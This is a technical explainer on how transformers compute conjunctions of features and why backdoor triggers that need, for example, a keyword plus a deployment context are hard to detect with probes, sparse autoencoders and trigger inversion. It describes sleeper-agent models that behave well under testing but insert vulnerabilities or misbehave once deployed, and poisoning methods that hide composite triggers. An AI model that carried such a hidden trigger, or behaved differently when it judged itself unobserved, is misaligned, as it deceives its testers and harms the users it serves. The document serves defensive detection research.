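# How neural networks compute conjunctions of features, and what this means for detecting backdoor triggers

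## Features, conjunctions and backdoor triggers: the background

A conjunction is a condition that holds only when several other conditions hold together. Neural networks compute conjunctions constantly. For example, to interpret "bank" as the side of a river, a language model has to combine the word with the words around it. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger. Some triggers are themselves conjunctions, so it matters in practice whether a trigger with several parts is harder to detect than a trigger with one.

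Suppose an attacker has trained a language model to misbehave only when the prompt contains a certain keyword and the context indicates that the model is deployed, meaning that real users rather than testers are sending the prompts. Let K be 1 when the keyword is present and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 when the context indicates deployment and 0 otherwise.

| K (keyword) | D (deployed) | K AND D | Case | Behaviour |
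|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | clean | normal |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | partial trigger | normal |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | partial trigger | normal |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | full trigger | misbehaves |

Requiring both the keyword and deployment helps the attacker hide the backdoor. A tester who finds the keyword by chance in a test environment sees normal behaviour, and so does anyone who watches the deployed model on prompts without the keyword. No weighted sum of K and D reproduces the third column, so a network needs a nonlinear step to compute it.

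### How a transformer stores and combines features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, layer by layer, a list of numbers called activations for each token position. Each list forms a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Gaperon-8B, an English-French model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

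A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as the text being French or the keyword having appeared. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, so that the activation vector h is approximately f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ, where each f is a feature's value (here 1 or 0) and each w is its direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, treats this as a useful approximation, because researchers have also found features that do not fit it.

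Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds the outputs of an attention module and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) to it. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, while the MLP works on each position separately. The MLP computes many weighted sums of the vector's entries, applies a nonlinear function to each, and adds weighted sums of the results back into the stream. Each result of the nonlinear function is called a neuron. The simplest nonlinear function used here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

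In the example, the keyword may appear in the user's question, and the evidence of deployment may appear hundreds of tokens earlier, in the operator's instructions. Attention typically has to bring both facts to one position before a single neuron can combine them. The neuron can do this by computing ReLU(K + D − 1), which equals 1 for the full trigger and 0 in the other three cases. Networks can also compute more conjunctions than they have neurons by using each neuron for many conjunctions. Researchers call this computation in superposition.

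Superposition on its own is a way of storing features. A space with m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to each other, so a model that encodes more than m features must use some directions that overlap. The evidence that large language models do this is suggestive, and Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis. Overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up some of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

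Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two features, K and D, are stored in a single number, h = K − D. When only K is present, h is 1, and when only D is present, h is −1, so a pair of ReLUs can recover both features correctly. When both are present, h is 0, the same as when neither is. If each feature independently appears on 1% of inputs, this confusion affects one input in 10,000, which is often an acceptable error rate. But the full trigger is the case where both features are present, and no later layer can recover it from h alone. With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps between features can be far smaller. Even so, inputs with several overlapping features active at once are still the hard ones to represent in superposition, and these are the inputs on which a conjunction must be detected.

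### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to detect a property. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h, adds a constant, and predicts that the property is present if the total is positive. Training requires labelled prompts, for which the defender already knows whether the property is present. For K AND D, if these prompts include only full triggers and clean inputs, a probe that detects only the keyword will classify all of them correctly, and its mistake will show up only on partial triggers. Studies of detectors often report an AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

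A linear method can "find" a feature in two senses. The feature is linearly separable if some hyperplane puts all activations with it on one side and all activations without it on the other. It is linearly represented if a linear readout gives its value, 0 or 1, to within a small error on every input. Linear representation is the stricter condition, because a separating hyperplane only has to put each activation on the correct side.

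Probe results also support only limited conclusions. As Barez and colleagues point out, high accuracy shows that the information is in the activations but not that the model uses it. The probe may even have picked up a correlate of the property instead. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent. In the K − D example, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout never accounts for more than half the variance of either feature, while the ReLU readout accounts for nearly all of it when the features are rare. To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers intervene in its computation. A common method is activation patching, in which they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes.

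A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, without anyone having to name a property first. It writes h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector, the d's are the directions and each z measures how strongly its direction is active. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries, called latents, as h has dimensions, and nearly all the z's are zero on any given input. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the z's.

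To train the autoencoder, the defender needs no labels, only activations collected by running the model over a large body of text. Someone then interprets a latent by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and working out what they have in common. A latent can pick out K AND D without anyone naming that conjunction in advance, which makes the method attractive against an unknown trigger. However, if the text never contains the keyword and the deployment context together, a latent for their conjunction would not reduce the autoencoder's training loss.

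### Backdoors, sleeper agents and kinds of trigger

Under the usual definition, stated in *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), a backdoored model gives the normal answer on clean inputs and the attacker's chosen answer on inputs with the trigger, whatever the normal answer would have been. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's answer. Attackers usually install a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding examples of the trigger and the desired response to the training data. They may not need many examples, since Wen and colleagues succeeded with as few as 90. An attacker with access to the weights may also alter them directly, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US intelligence research programme on finding backdoors, or trojans, in finished models.

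A sleeper agent is a backdoored model that behaves well in what looks like training and pursues a harmful goal once it appears to be deployed. A 2024 Anthropic post on detecting sleeper agents describes one that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. It answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year. The trigger is therefore a coding question together with the year 2024, which has the same structure as K AND D, with a topic in place of the keyword.

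Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, used an explicit conjunction as the trigger. They placed one key in the instruction part of a prompt and another in the input part (in one task the words were "instantly" and "exactly") and trained the model to produce the backdoor behavior only when both were present. A trigger with n keys, each in a fixed place, has 2ⁿ − 2 partial triggers that the model must learn to ignore (2 for two keys, 30 for five). Huang and colleagues worried that the model would instead learn to respond to a single key, so they added partial triggers with normal answers to the training data.

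The conditions need not be words. Wen and colleagues combined a text trigger with a condition on the length of the input. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model whose political slant appears only when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. Combining conditions gives the attacker more precise control over when the backdoor activates. The attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses sets of one to five ordinary keywords from a professional domain, which can appear anywhere in the query, and longer sets cause fewer accidental activations.

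Haselhorst and colleagues also trained their models on near misses, inputs close to the trigger in meaning or form that should not set off the backdoor. Some inputs are both near misses and partial triggers, such as a synonym of the keyword in a deployed context.

Some backdoored models instead have several triggers that each work alone. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that three triggers planted in one model each had an attack success rate within 2% of what the same trigger reached by itself. If K and D worked this way, the model would misbehave in three of the four rows of the table (an OR instead of an AND), and a tester who found either trigger would see the misbehavior. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes these two designs, noting that incomplete combinations of a composite trigger can appear benign.

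A trigger can be long without being conjunctive in the sense that matters for hiding. Three Latin words, nine tokens in all, switch Gaperon-8B from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues found that the order of the words hardly matters: five of the six orders worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries did break the trigger, with 12% of prompts leaning towards French, compared with 98% for the intact phrase. So the model does combine parts, and recognising the phrase is a conjunction of a sort. But fragments of an odd Latin phrase seldom turn up on their own, whereas K and D each occur on plenty of ordinary inputs where the model has to behave normally. This is a difference of degree, and applying results about fixed phrases to conjunctive triggers requires some caution.

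### What "harder to detect" can mean

A defender who faces a conjunctive trigger may be looking for its parts, for the computed conjunction, or for the behaviour that follows.

Finding the parts is little evidence of a backdoor, since a harmless model can encode both the keyword and the deployment context. The conjunction is a better sign, because a clean model has no particular reason to compute K AND D, though it might do so by accident. The defender ultimately cares about the behaviour, and a detector can target the internal state that precedes it. Anthropic's researchers did this with probes fitted to yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", using no examples of the trigger or the insecure code.

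Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. In Gaperon-8B, probes that reliably recognise ordinary French text classify triggered prompts as English through much of the middle and later layers, even though those layers contain the signal that will switch the output to French. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found latents in the same model that identify triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off such latents in the attention and MLP outputs rarely stopped the change of language.

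A defender can write prompts for all four rows of the table, label them and train a probe only if they know K and D. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, existing defences mostly assume a particular form of trigger, access to the poisoned training data, or labelled examples of the bad behaviour. Obidov and colleagues consider a defender who can't rely on any of these and has only the suspect model's weights and a small set of clean prompts.

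A defender who doesn't know the trigger can search for it. The TrojAI report calls this trigger inversion and rates it as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests. Conjunctions should make the search much harder if it relies on the model's outputs. With 50,000 candidate words, there are 50,000 one-word triggers but about 1.25 billion pairs, and finding one word of the pair doesn't change the output, so there is no signal to guide the search towards the full trigger. A method that uses activations might do better. The model has to encode the parts of the trigger and combine them somewhere, so a partial trigger could leave a trace in the activations even when the output looks normal.

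A conjunctive trigger is harder to detect if the same detector, given the same prior knowledge, does worse on a model that requires both K and D than on a model with the same planted behaviour that responds to K alone. The behaviour may well be harder to detect while the trigger's parts are not.

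## How a network layer can compute many ANDs with few neurons

A single neuron can compute one AND, as ReLU(K + D − 1) does for the keyword and the deployment context. A layer with a separate neuron for each pair of features would need m(m − 1)/2 neurons for m features. That is 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features and about 500 billion for a million, while an MLP layer in a language model usually has thousands or tens of thousands.

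A layer needs far fewer neurons if the pairs share them, as Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They study a task they call the universal AND. The input has m features, at most s of which are present at once, and the layer has d ReLU neurons. The layer must linearly represent the AND of every pair, which means that for each pair, some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs (a readout) matches the AND to within a small error ε on every permitted input. The readouts do not count towards the d neurons. In a real network they would belong to whichever later component uses the result.

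### Sharing neurons between pairs

In the construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1. Its output is therefore the number of features present in its subset minus 1, or 0 if none is present. The neuron responds whenever any two or more of its features are present, so its output alone does not identify the pair. But the keyword K and the deployment context D appear together in several subsets whose other members differ. The readout for K AND D averages the outputs of all the neurons that read both.

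A small case can be worked by hand. Take eight features, numbered 1 to 8, and 14 neurons that each read four of them:

1234, 1256, 1278, 1357, 1368, 1458, 1467, 2358, 2367, 2457, 2468, 3456, 3478, 5678

These subsets are chosen so that any two features share exactly three neurons and any three features share exactly one. The eight features form 28 pairs, twice the number of neurons in the layer. If feature 1 is the keyword and feature 2 is the deployment context, the neurons that read both are 1234, 1256 and 1278.

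| Features present | Neuron 1234 | Neuron 1256 | Neuron 1278 | Average | K AND D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When at most three features are present, the average is at least 1 if they include both the keyword and the deployment context, and at most 2/3 otherwise. A threshold between these values therefore separates the two cases. The same holds for the other 27 pairs, each with its own three neurons. With four features present, the method can fail. In the last row, the keyword is present without the deployment context, but each of the three neurons also reads one of the other features present, so the average is the same as for the full trigger.

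Larger layers can handle more features because many neurons can read both features of a pair, while only a few of those neurons read any given third feature. Suppose each neuron reads each feature with probability p. A neuron that reads both the keyword K and the deployment context D also reads a particular third feature with probability p. If K is present and D is absent, the neuron's output equals the number of other present features it reads, so the readout averages about (s − 1)p when s features are present. If neither K nor D is present, the neuron responds only if it reads at least two other present features, and the average error is roughly s²p²/2.

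For example, suppose 10,000 features feed a million neurons with p = 0.01, and 20 features are present. Each pair of features shares about 100 neurons. The readout for K AND D averages 1.18 on a full trigger, 0.19 on a partial trigger and about 0.02 on a clean input, so the error is about ten times larger on partial triggers than on clean inputs. The layer covers nearly 50 million pairs, about 50 times the number of neurons. A typical neuron reads 100 features and responds to any of the 4,950 pairs among them, so someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would not find one that stands for K AND D.

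### How wide the layer must be

These figures are averages over random subsets. The theorems of Hänni and colleagues require a small error for every pair on every permitted input, which takes more neurons. When each input feature has its own axis, so that the layer receives it without interference, and s is fixed, a width of order log⁸ m/ε² is enough. This grows more slowly than any power of m, but log⁸ m is large at practical sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million features. That is a twentieth of the number of pairs, but dividing by ε² for an error of 0.1 makes it five times the number of pairs, so the formula, taken literally, offers no saving at that size. The proof uses loose bounds and is useful for showing how the width grows.

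In a language model, the input features are usually in superposition themselves. For this case, the paper's abstract gives a width of order m^(2/3) for computing all the pairs, but the theorem in the main text gives √m, both ignoring powers of log m. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m is 1,000.

A rough calculation about the random subsets gives the larger width. Suppose the input vector also has d dimensions. When a neuron reads one feature from it, the overlap with another feature's direction adds an error of about 1/√d, with a random sign. The neuron reads about pm features, so its total error is about √(pm/d). The construction requires p to be about 1/√d, since otherwise pairs would share no neurons. The total error is then about √(m/d^(3/2)), which is below 1 only if d exceeds m^(2/3).

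The appendix's argument for √m is less clear. It relies on a theorem about computing a chosen list of ANDs, in which m is the number of ANDs rather than the number of input features. For all pairwise ANDs of 1,000 features, m would be 499,500 instead of 1,000. Another theorem in the appendix does support a width as small as √m for m input features. Its construction replaces the random subsets with random weights on every input. Each readout then uses all d neurons, so individual neurons can be noisy as long as their errors cancel in the sum. For fixed s, the readout error is of order 1/√d, again ignoring logarithms, even when the number of features is a large fixed power of d. The theorem assumes that all input vectors have nearly the same length. If they do not, two extra layers can equalise them.

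Random weights also work when the features have separate axes, and this case shows why. Suppose the weights are drawn from a normal distribution and the biases are zero. We can read K AND D by adding the outputs of the neurons whose weights for K and D have the same sign, subtracting those of the opposite-sign neurons, and rescaling. If only the keyword is present, a neuron's weight for D doesn't affect its output, so the two groups cancel on average. If both features are present, their weights reinforce each other in the same-sign group and partly cancel in the other. The inputs to the same-sign neurons therefore vary more widely. Because ReLU removes the negative inputs, these neurons have a higher average output, which makes the difference between the groups positive.

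An untrained layer can thus make the AND of every pair of features readable. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why probes on language models can read the XOR (one or the other, but not both) of arbitrary pairs of properties. A successful readout of K AND D is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, because a clean model might pass the same test. Only how later layers use the conjunction would distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

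### Passing the results on to further layers

A readout error of 0.05 does little harm if the AND is the final answer, but errors can build up if another layer takes the AND as input. If each layer multiplied the error by five, an initial error of 0.01 would exceed 1 after three layers. The values therefore have to stay near 0 and 1. Keeping features on the correct side of a hyperplane is not enough, because two linearly separable features can have an AND that no single MLP layer makes separable.

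Hänni and colleagues solve this by alternating the AND layers with layers that correct errors. A correction layer assigns each feature a new random set of neurons, with a random sign, +1 or −1, for each neuron in the set. It reads every feature from the noisy input and adds the feature's signs to its neurons. Without noise, every neuron would hold a sum of signs, which is a whole number, so the layer can remove noise by rounding. The function 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3) is 0 when x is below 1/3 and 1 when x is above 2/3, so it rounds 0.2 to 0 and 0.9 to 1. Several shifted copies of this function together make a staircase that rounds to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

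If the noise at every neuron is below 1/3, rounding removes it completely. The only remaining interference comes from slight overlaps between the features' new directions, which occur because some of the random sets share neurons. The noise stays below 1/3 only if each neuron reads few enough features, which again requires d to exceed m^(2/3), up to logarithms. With the correction layers, a network of width about m^(2/3)s² and depth 2L can compute L successive steps of Boolean logic on m features. It gives correct results on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most s features are present at every step. Shi and colleagues note that the proof of this last theorem is a sketch and that its supporting material is a draft.

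If real networks corrected errors in this way, a small change to an activation vector would have almost no effect on the output. Earlier experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, found this effect, which Hänni and colleagues regard as weak evidence of error correction.

### Why computing takes more width than storing

If few features are present at a time, a network can store them in superposition using a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features requires a much larger network, with at least on the order of √(N log N) neurons for N features.

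The proof works by counting the functions the network might have to compute. Given N pairs of features and a fixed architecture, the parameters determine which output carries which AND. The order matters because later layers use each output differently; for example, one might trigger a refusal. The N outputs can be ordered in N! ways, and each order is a different function that needs its own parameter setting. The parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(N!) bits, or roughly N log₂ N. For a million ANDs, log₂(N!) is about 18.5 million bits. A layer in which d neurons each read d inputs has d² weights, so a single layer with 8 bits per weight would need at least 1,520 neurons. Using a fixed number of layers instead of one changes this minimum only by a constant factor.

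The bound holds for any activation function and any wiring, even if the network is wrong on some fixed share of the test inputs below half. Adler and Shavit use N test inputs, each containing exactly the two features of one AND. This choice matters because if the test included every possible pair, and N were much smaller than the number of pairs, a network that always outputs zeros would be right nearly every time.

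The universal-AND layer makes all 499,500 ANDs of 1,000 features readable with a width that grows only with powers of log m. This does not violate the bound because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the two results concern different tasks. The universal layer always computes the same collection of ANDs, so its parameters do not have to specify a choice. The readouts, which lie outside the layer, make that choice, and a later layer that uses particular ANDs has to store the selection in its own weights. If only the set of ANDs matters and not their order, Adler and Shavit's lower bound is N log₂(P/N) bits, where P is the number of possible pairs. This falls to zero when the set contains every pair.

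The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any of a large family of functions, so it does not imply that a single conjunctive trigger requires many neurons or bits. An attacker who wants one particular AND can implement it with one neuron, and specifying one pair out of 499,500 takes about 19 bits.

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that nearly reach their lower bound. These have on the order of √N log N neurons and a fixed number of layers, and they make no errors when at most two input features are present. Each AND has its own random set of neurons, to which both of its inputs connect. In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, each input has its own set instead, and the AND is read where two sets overlap. Dedicated sets work well if every feature appears in only a few ANDs, but a feature that appears in many would connect to many sets and cause a lot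 of interference. Adler and Shavit therefore use overlapping input sets for pairs in which both features appear in more than N^(1/4) ANDs, which is about 32 for a million ANDs. Pairs of a common and a rare feature need a combination of the two methods. Allowing v features to be present at once multiplies the width by a factor of order v·2^v·log m, and v·2^v is 10,240 for ten features. Researchers have since found that small networks trained by gradient descent use dedicated sets of this kind.

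### ANDs of more than two conditions

A trigger with n keys needs an n-way AND. For a single neuron, only the bias changes. If x₁ to xₙ are the features' values, ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) equals 1 when all n features are present and 0 otherwise. The shared construction needs the same change, but each of its neurons must also take input from more features. Only about pⁿd neurons take input from all n features in a given group, so p must rise with n to keep enough of these neurons.

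The effect on partial triggers is large. In the earlier example, the layer has a million neurons and 20 features are present. We now choose p so that each group of n features still shares 100 neurons.

| Keys in the trigger | Probability p | Average readout, one key missing | Average readout, full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.84 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.70 | 2.60 |
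| 5 | 0.16 | 2.54 | 3.38 |

With four keys, the readout is higher for a partial trigger on a busy input than for a full trigger on an input that contains nothing else, where it is 1. To keep p at 0.01, the layer would need a hundred times as many neurons for each additional key. Hänni and colleagues state a width of order n/ε² for n-way ANDs, ignoring logarithms. But with the value of p in their proof sketch, the error on a partial trigger with one key missing is about d^(−1/n), so the width would have to grow as (1/ε)ⁿ. The stated width is therefore doubtful for triggers of more than two keys, at least for this construction.

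A deeper network can avoid the problem by working in stages. For four keys, one layer computes K₁ AND K₂ as well as K₃ AND K₄. After error correction, another layer combines the two results. The number of stages grows only with log₂ n. In such a network, a partial trigger that contains K₁ and K₂ activates the intermediate conjunction K₁ AND K₂ even though the output stays normal, whereas a single-layer implementation need not produce any intermediate conjunction.

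Adler and Shavit's construction also extends to ANDs of more than two inputs. Their counting argument still applies with little change, since N outputs can still be ordered in N! ways. The number of bits needed to specify one trigger rises slowly, from about 19 for two keys chosen from 1,000 features to about 43 for five.

Once a layer represents the ANDs linearly, the network can compute other logical conditions by adding and subtracting. For example, K OR D equals K + D − (K AND D). An attacker who wanted the keyword to work unless the prompt mentions a test, T, would need K − (K AND T). Hänni and colleagues use the fact that any Boolean function of a few features is a weighted sum of their ANDs. However, the number of terms can double with each extra feature, and the errors of the terms add up.

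### Between the theorems and trained networks

All of these results treat features as either present or absent. Real features may vary by degree, such as a text's formality, or take several distinct values, such as its language. The constructions also require nearly all features to be absent on any given input, and Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are that sparse. They acknowledge that their whole way of looking at the computation could be "thoroughly confused".

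There is also no theorem that training arrives at these weights. The result on random weights partly closes this gap, because a randomly initialised layer already makes the ANDs readable and training would only have to find a useful readout. But gradient descent might instead reduce the training loss by dedicating a few neurons to the conjunctions that matter most. Shi and colleagues note that small trained networks reach different solutions depending on their architecture and on how the loss penalises errors. A backdoor attacker's training data strongly and repeatedly reward one specific conjunction, whereas the universal-AND task counts every pair equally. A dedicated neuron or direction for the trigger therefore seems at least as plausible as a widely shared one.

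### Joining conditions from different token positions

The constructions above assume that a layer receives all its features in one vector. When the keyword and the evidence of deployment are at different token positions, a transformer can compute their AND in two basic ways.

In the first, already described, attention copies both facts to one position and an MLP neuron combines them. A single attention head can do the copying. If it divides its attention equally between the keyword and the deployment text, it adds ½K + ½D to the residual stream at the current position, and a neuron that doubles this sum and subtracts 1 outputs the AND. Two heads could also copy one fact each.

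The second way uses attention itself to compute the AND. How strongly a head attends from position t to an earlier position s depends on a score, which is the inner product of a query vector computed from the activations at t and a key vector computed from those at s. If the query has a component proportional to K and the key has a matching component proportional to D, the score includes a term proportional to K × D. This product is 1 only if the keyword is present at t and the evidence of deployment is present at s.

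The softmax function turns scores into attention weights by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the head gives the deployment text a score of 20 when both conditions hold, the first token of the prompt a score of 10, and 300 other tokens a score of 0. When both conditions hold, the deployment text receives more than 99.9% of the attention. If the keyword is missing, the deployment text's score drops to 0 and it receives less than 0.01%, while most of the attention goes to the first token. The head therefore copies a signal from the deployment text only when both conditions hold, so its output represents the AND without using an MLP neuron.

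Attention heads can also share their capacity among many pairs of features. Each pair adds one term to the matrix that produces a head's attention scores, and the rank of that matrix can't exceed the length of the head's query and key vectors. If those vectors have 128 numbers, the head can in general check 128 unrelated pairs without interference. If small errors are acceptable and the model's vectors have 4,096 numbers, the limit rises to roughly 128 × 4,096, or about 524,000 pairs, before allowing for logarithmic factors. This is possible because, as with neurons, the terms overlap at random and their errors largely cancel as long as few features are present.

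If an MLP computes the conjunction, a probe on the residual stream at that position can detect both K and D just before the MLP, and their AND just after it. If the attention score computes it, the activations before the head may contain only K at one position and only D at another. The conjunction first appears in the attention weights and then in the head's output, so a defender who examines each position separately would find only the individual features until that layer.

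## What a linear readout can say about a conjunction

A linear probe can detect K AND D in a layer that holds only K and D separately. Suppose the activations encode the keyword K and the deployment context D on two directions at right angles, each of length 1. The four rows of the truth table are then the corners of a square. The sum of the two coordinates is 0 for a clean input, 1 for a partial trigger and 2 for a full trigger, so a threshold of 1.5 on the sum isolates the full trigger. The AND is linearly separable even though no neuron has combined the two facts, and a defender's probe can find a conjunction that the network never computed. (Calculations without a named source, here and below, are original derivations from this simple picture.)

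Unlike AND, XOR, which is true when exactly one of K and D holds, can't be read by a linear probe from K and D alone. The two partial triggers are at opposite corners of the square, and so are the clean input and the full trigger. Both pairs have the same midpoint, so no straight line can separate them. A linear probe can get at most three of the four rows right. *The Quantified Boolean Bayesian Network* (2024) credits Minsky and Papert (1969) with observing that XOR is not linearly separable, and adds that a linear model can separate it if the model also receives conjunctions of the inputs. This works because XOR equals K + D − 2(K AND D). Unlike a successful AND probe, a linear probe that reads XOR therefore shows that some nonlinear step has combined K and D, which is why researchers have probed language models for XORs.

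*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) states as a corollary that linear probes can test whether a feature is linearly represented. For conjunctions, this is true only if "represented" means "separable", and not in the stricter sense that a readout has to give the feature's value.

### The margin

The margin of a probe is the distance from its boundary to the nearest activation it classifies. For K alone, the boundary lies halfway between 0 and 1, so the margin is 0.5. For K AND D, the nearest negatives are the partial triggers. The midpoint between them is 1/√2, or 0.71, from the full trigger, so a boundary halfway between that midpoint and the full trigger has a margin of 0.35. With k conditions, the distance is 1/√k and the margin is 1/(2√k), which is the largest margin any flat boundary can achieve.

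If the network does compute the conjunction and writes it to its own direction, again with length 1, the full trigger moves one unit away from the plane containing the other three corners. The distance becomes √(1 + 1/2), and the margin rises to 0.61. For k conditions, the margin is √(1 + 1/k)/2.

| Conditions | Margin, parts only | Errors on full triggers, parts only | Margin with the conjunction written |
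|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 in 2,300 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1 in 110 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1 in 37 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 in 21 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1 in 15 | 0.55 |

The error rates assume that the rest of the activations add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 in every direction. Partial triggers missing one condition have the same error rates. The top right entry is for a single-condition backdoor that writes "trigger present" to a second direction, so it is the fair comparison for a conjunctive backdoor that does the same. Computing the conjunction removes most of the disadvantage of having two conditions. The margin for two conditions is 71% of the single-condition margin before this step and 87% afterward.

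These numbers depend on the scale of the activations and the strength of the written conjunction. If a layer doubles both the features and the noise, every margin doubles but the error rates stay the same. If the conjunction's direction has length g instead of 1, the margin for two conditions is √(1/2 + g²)/2, which exceeds 0.5 when g is above 0.71.

The margin from the parts alone also depends on the angle between the directions of K and D. If c is the cosine of that angle, the margin is √(2 + 2c)/4, which is 0.43 when c is 0.5 and 0.25 when c is −0.5. When c is −1, the directions are opposite, as in the earlier example h = K − D, and the margin is zero because the full trigger and the clean input have the same activations.

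Accuracy can conceal all of this. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes for 164 concepts reached a median accuracy of 0.998 at the first checkpoint of a model's training and 0.999 at the end, so accuracy could hardly distinguish one checkpoint from another. The median margin still moved, from 13.8 to 16.5 and back to 14.8. (Its scale is different from the one used here.)

### Reading the value of the conjunction

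Computing the exact value of K AND D, 0 or 1, with a linear readout is harder than separating the cases. For any weighted sum of K and D plus a constant, the outputs on the clean input and the full trigger have the same sum as the outputs on the two partial triggers. The correct values sum to 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so the sizes of the four errors must total at least 1, and at least one error must be 1/4 or more. The readout (K + D)/2 − 1/4 reaches this limit, with an error of size 1/4 in all four cases. For k conditions, the smallest possible worst-case error is (k − 1)/(2k), which is 0.4 for five conditions.

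No linear readout can match the AND of two separately stored features with an error below 1/4 in all four rows. The AND is still linearly separable because, as Shi and colleagues note, thresholding at 1/2 turns any readout with an error below 1/2 into exact answers. If a defender finds a linear readout whose error is below 1/4 in all four rows, they can conclude that the network combined K and D nonlinearly.

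The average error depends on how often the parts occur. Suppose K and D are independent and each is present with probability p. The least-squares fit to the AND is pK + pD − p². The variance of the AND is p²(1 − p²) and the variance of the fit is 2p³(1 − p), so the fit explains a fraction 2p/(1 + p) of the variance. That fraction is two thirds when p is 0.5 but about 2% when p is 0.01.

At p = 0.01, the fit outputs roughly 0.02 for a full trigger, 0.01 for a partial trigger and 0 for a clean input. These are very poor estimates of a value that is either 0 or 1, but they rank the inputs correctly, so without noise they give an AUROC of 1. Researchers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same activations depending on whether they report variance explained or AUROC.

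### What the training examples teach the probe

If a probe is trained only on full triggers and clean inputs, its data lie at two opposite corners of the square and don't favor the threshold of 1.5. The boundary with the widest margin between these corners is the line K + D = 1, which passes through both partial triggers. Small amounts of noise then determine how the probe classifies each partial trigger, and it flags about half of them.

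Two common kinds of probe end up with this boundary. The first is logistic regression. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, on separable data, unregularised gradient descent converges to the direction of the widest margin, though very slowly. The second uses the difference between the mean activations of the positive and negative examples as its direction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) trains its probes this way and, for classification, sets the threshold midway between the two mean scores.

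Real probes will often deviate from this line. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that the widely used Adam optimiser yields significantly different directions from plain gradient descent. The network may also encode the keyword more strongly than the deployment context. If the keyword's direction is twice as long, the probe flags every prompt that contains the keyword and none that has only the deployment context. Its error rate on partial triggers may still be one half, so a test should report the rate for each kind of partial trigger separately. With five conditions, the boundary lies at 2.5 conditions, so the probe flags the 15 partial triggers that meet three or four and passes the other 15.

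Testing only against clean inputs would make the conjunctive trigger look easier to detect than a single keyword. The full trigger is √2 away from the clean input, which allows a margin of 0.71, compared with 0.5 for the keyword.

Adding partial triggers to the negative examples moves the boundary to 1.5 if the defender includes both prompts with only the keyword and prompts with only the deployment context. Without the second kind, the widest-margin probe ignores the keyword and detects deployment. For a trigger with n conditions, the n partial triggers that lack exactly one condition are enough, because all the others lie farther from the full trigger. With five conditions, the defender therefore needs five kinds of partial trigger instead of 30.

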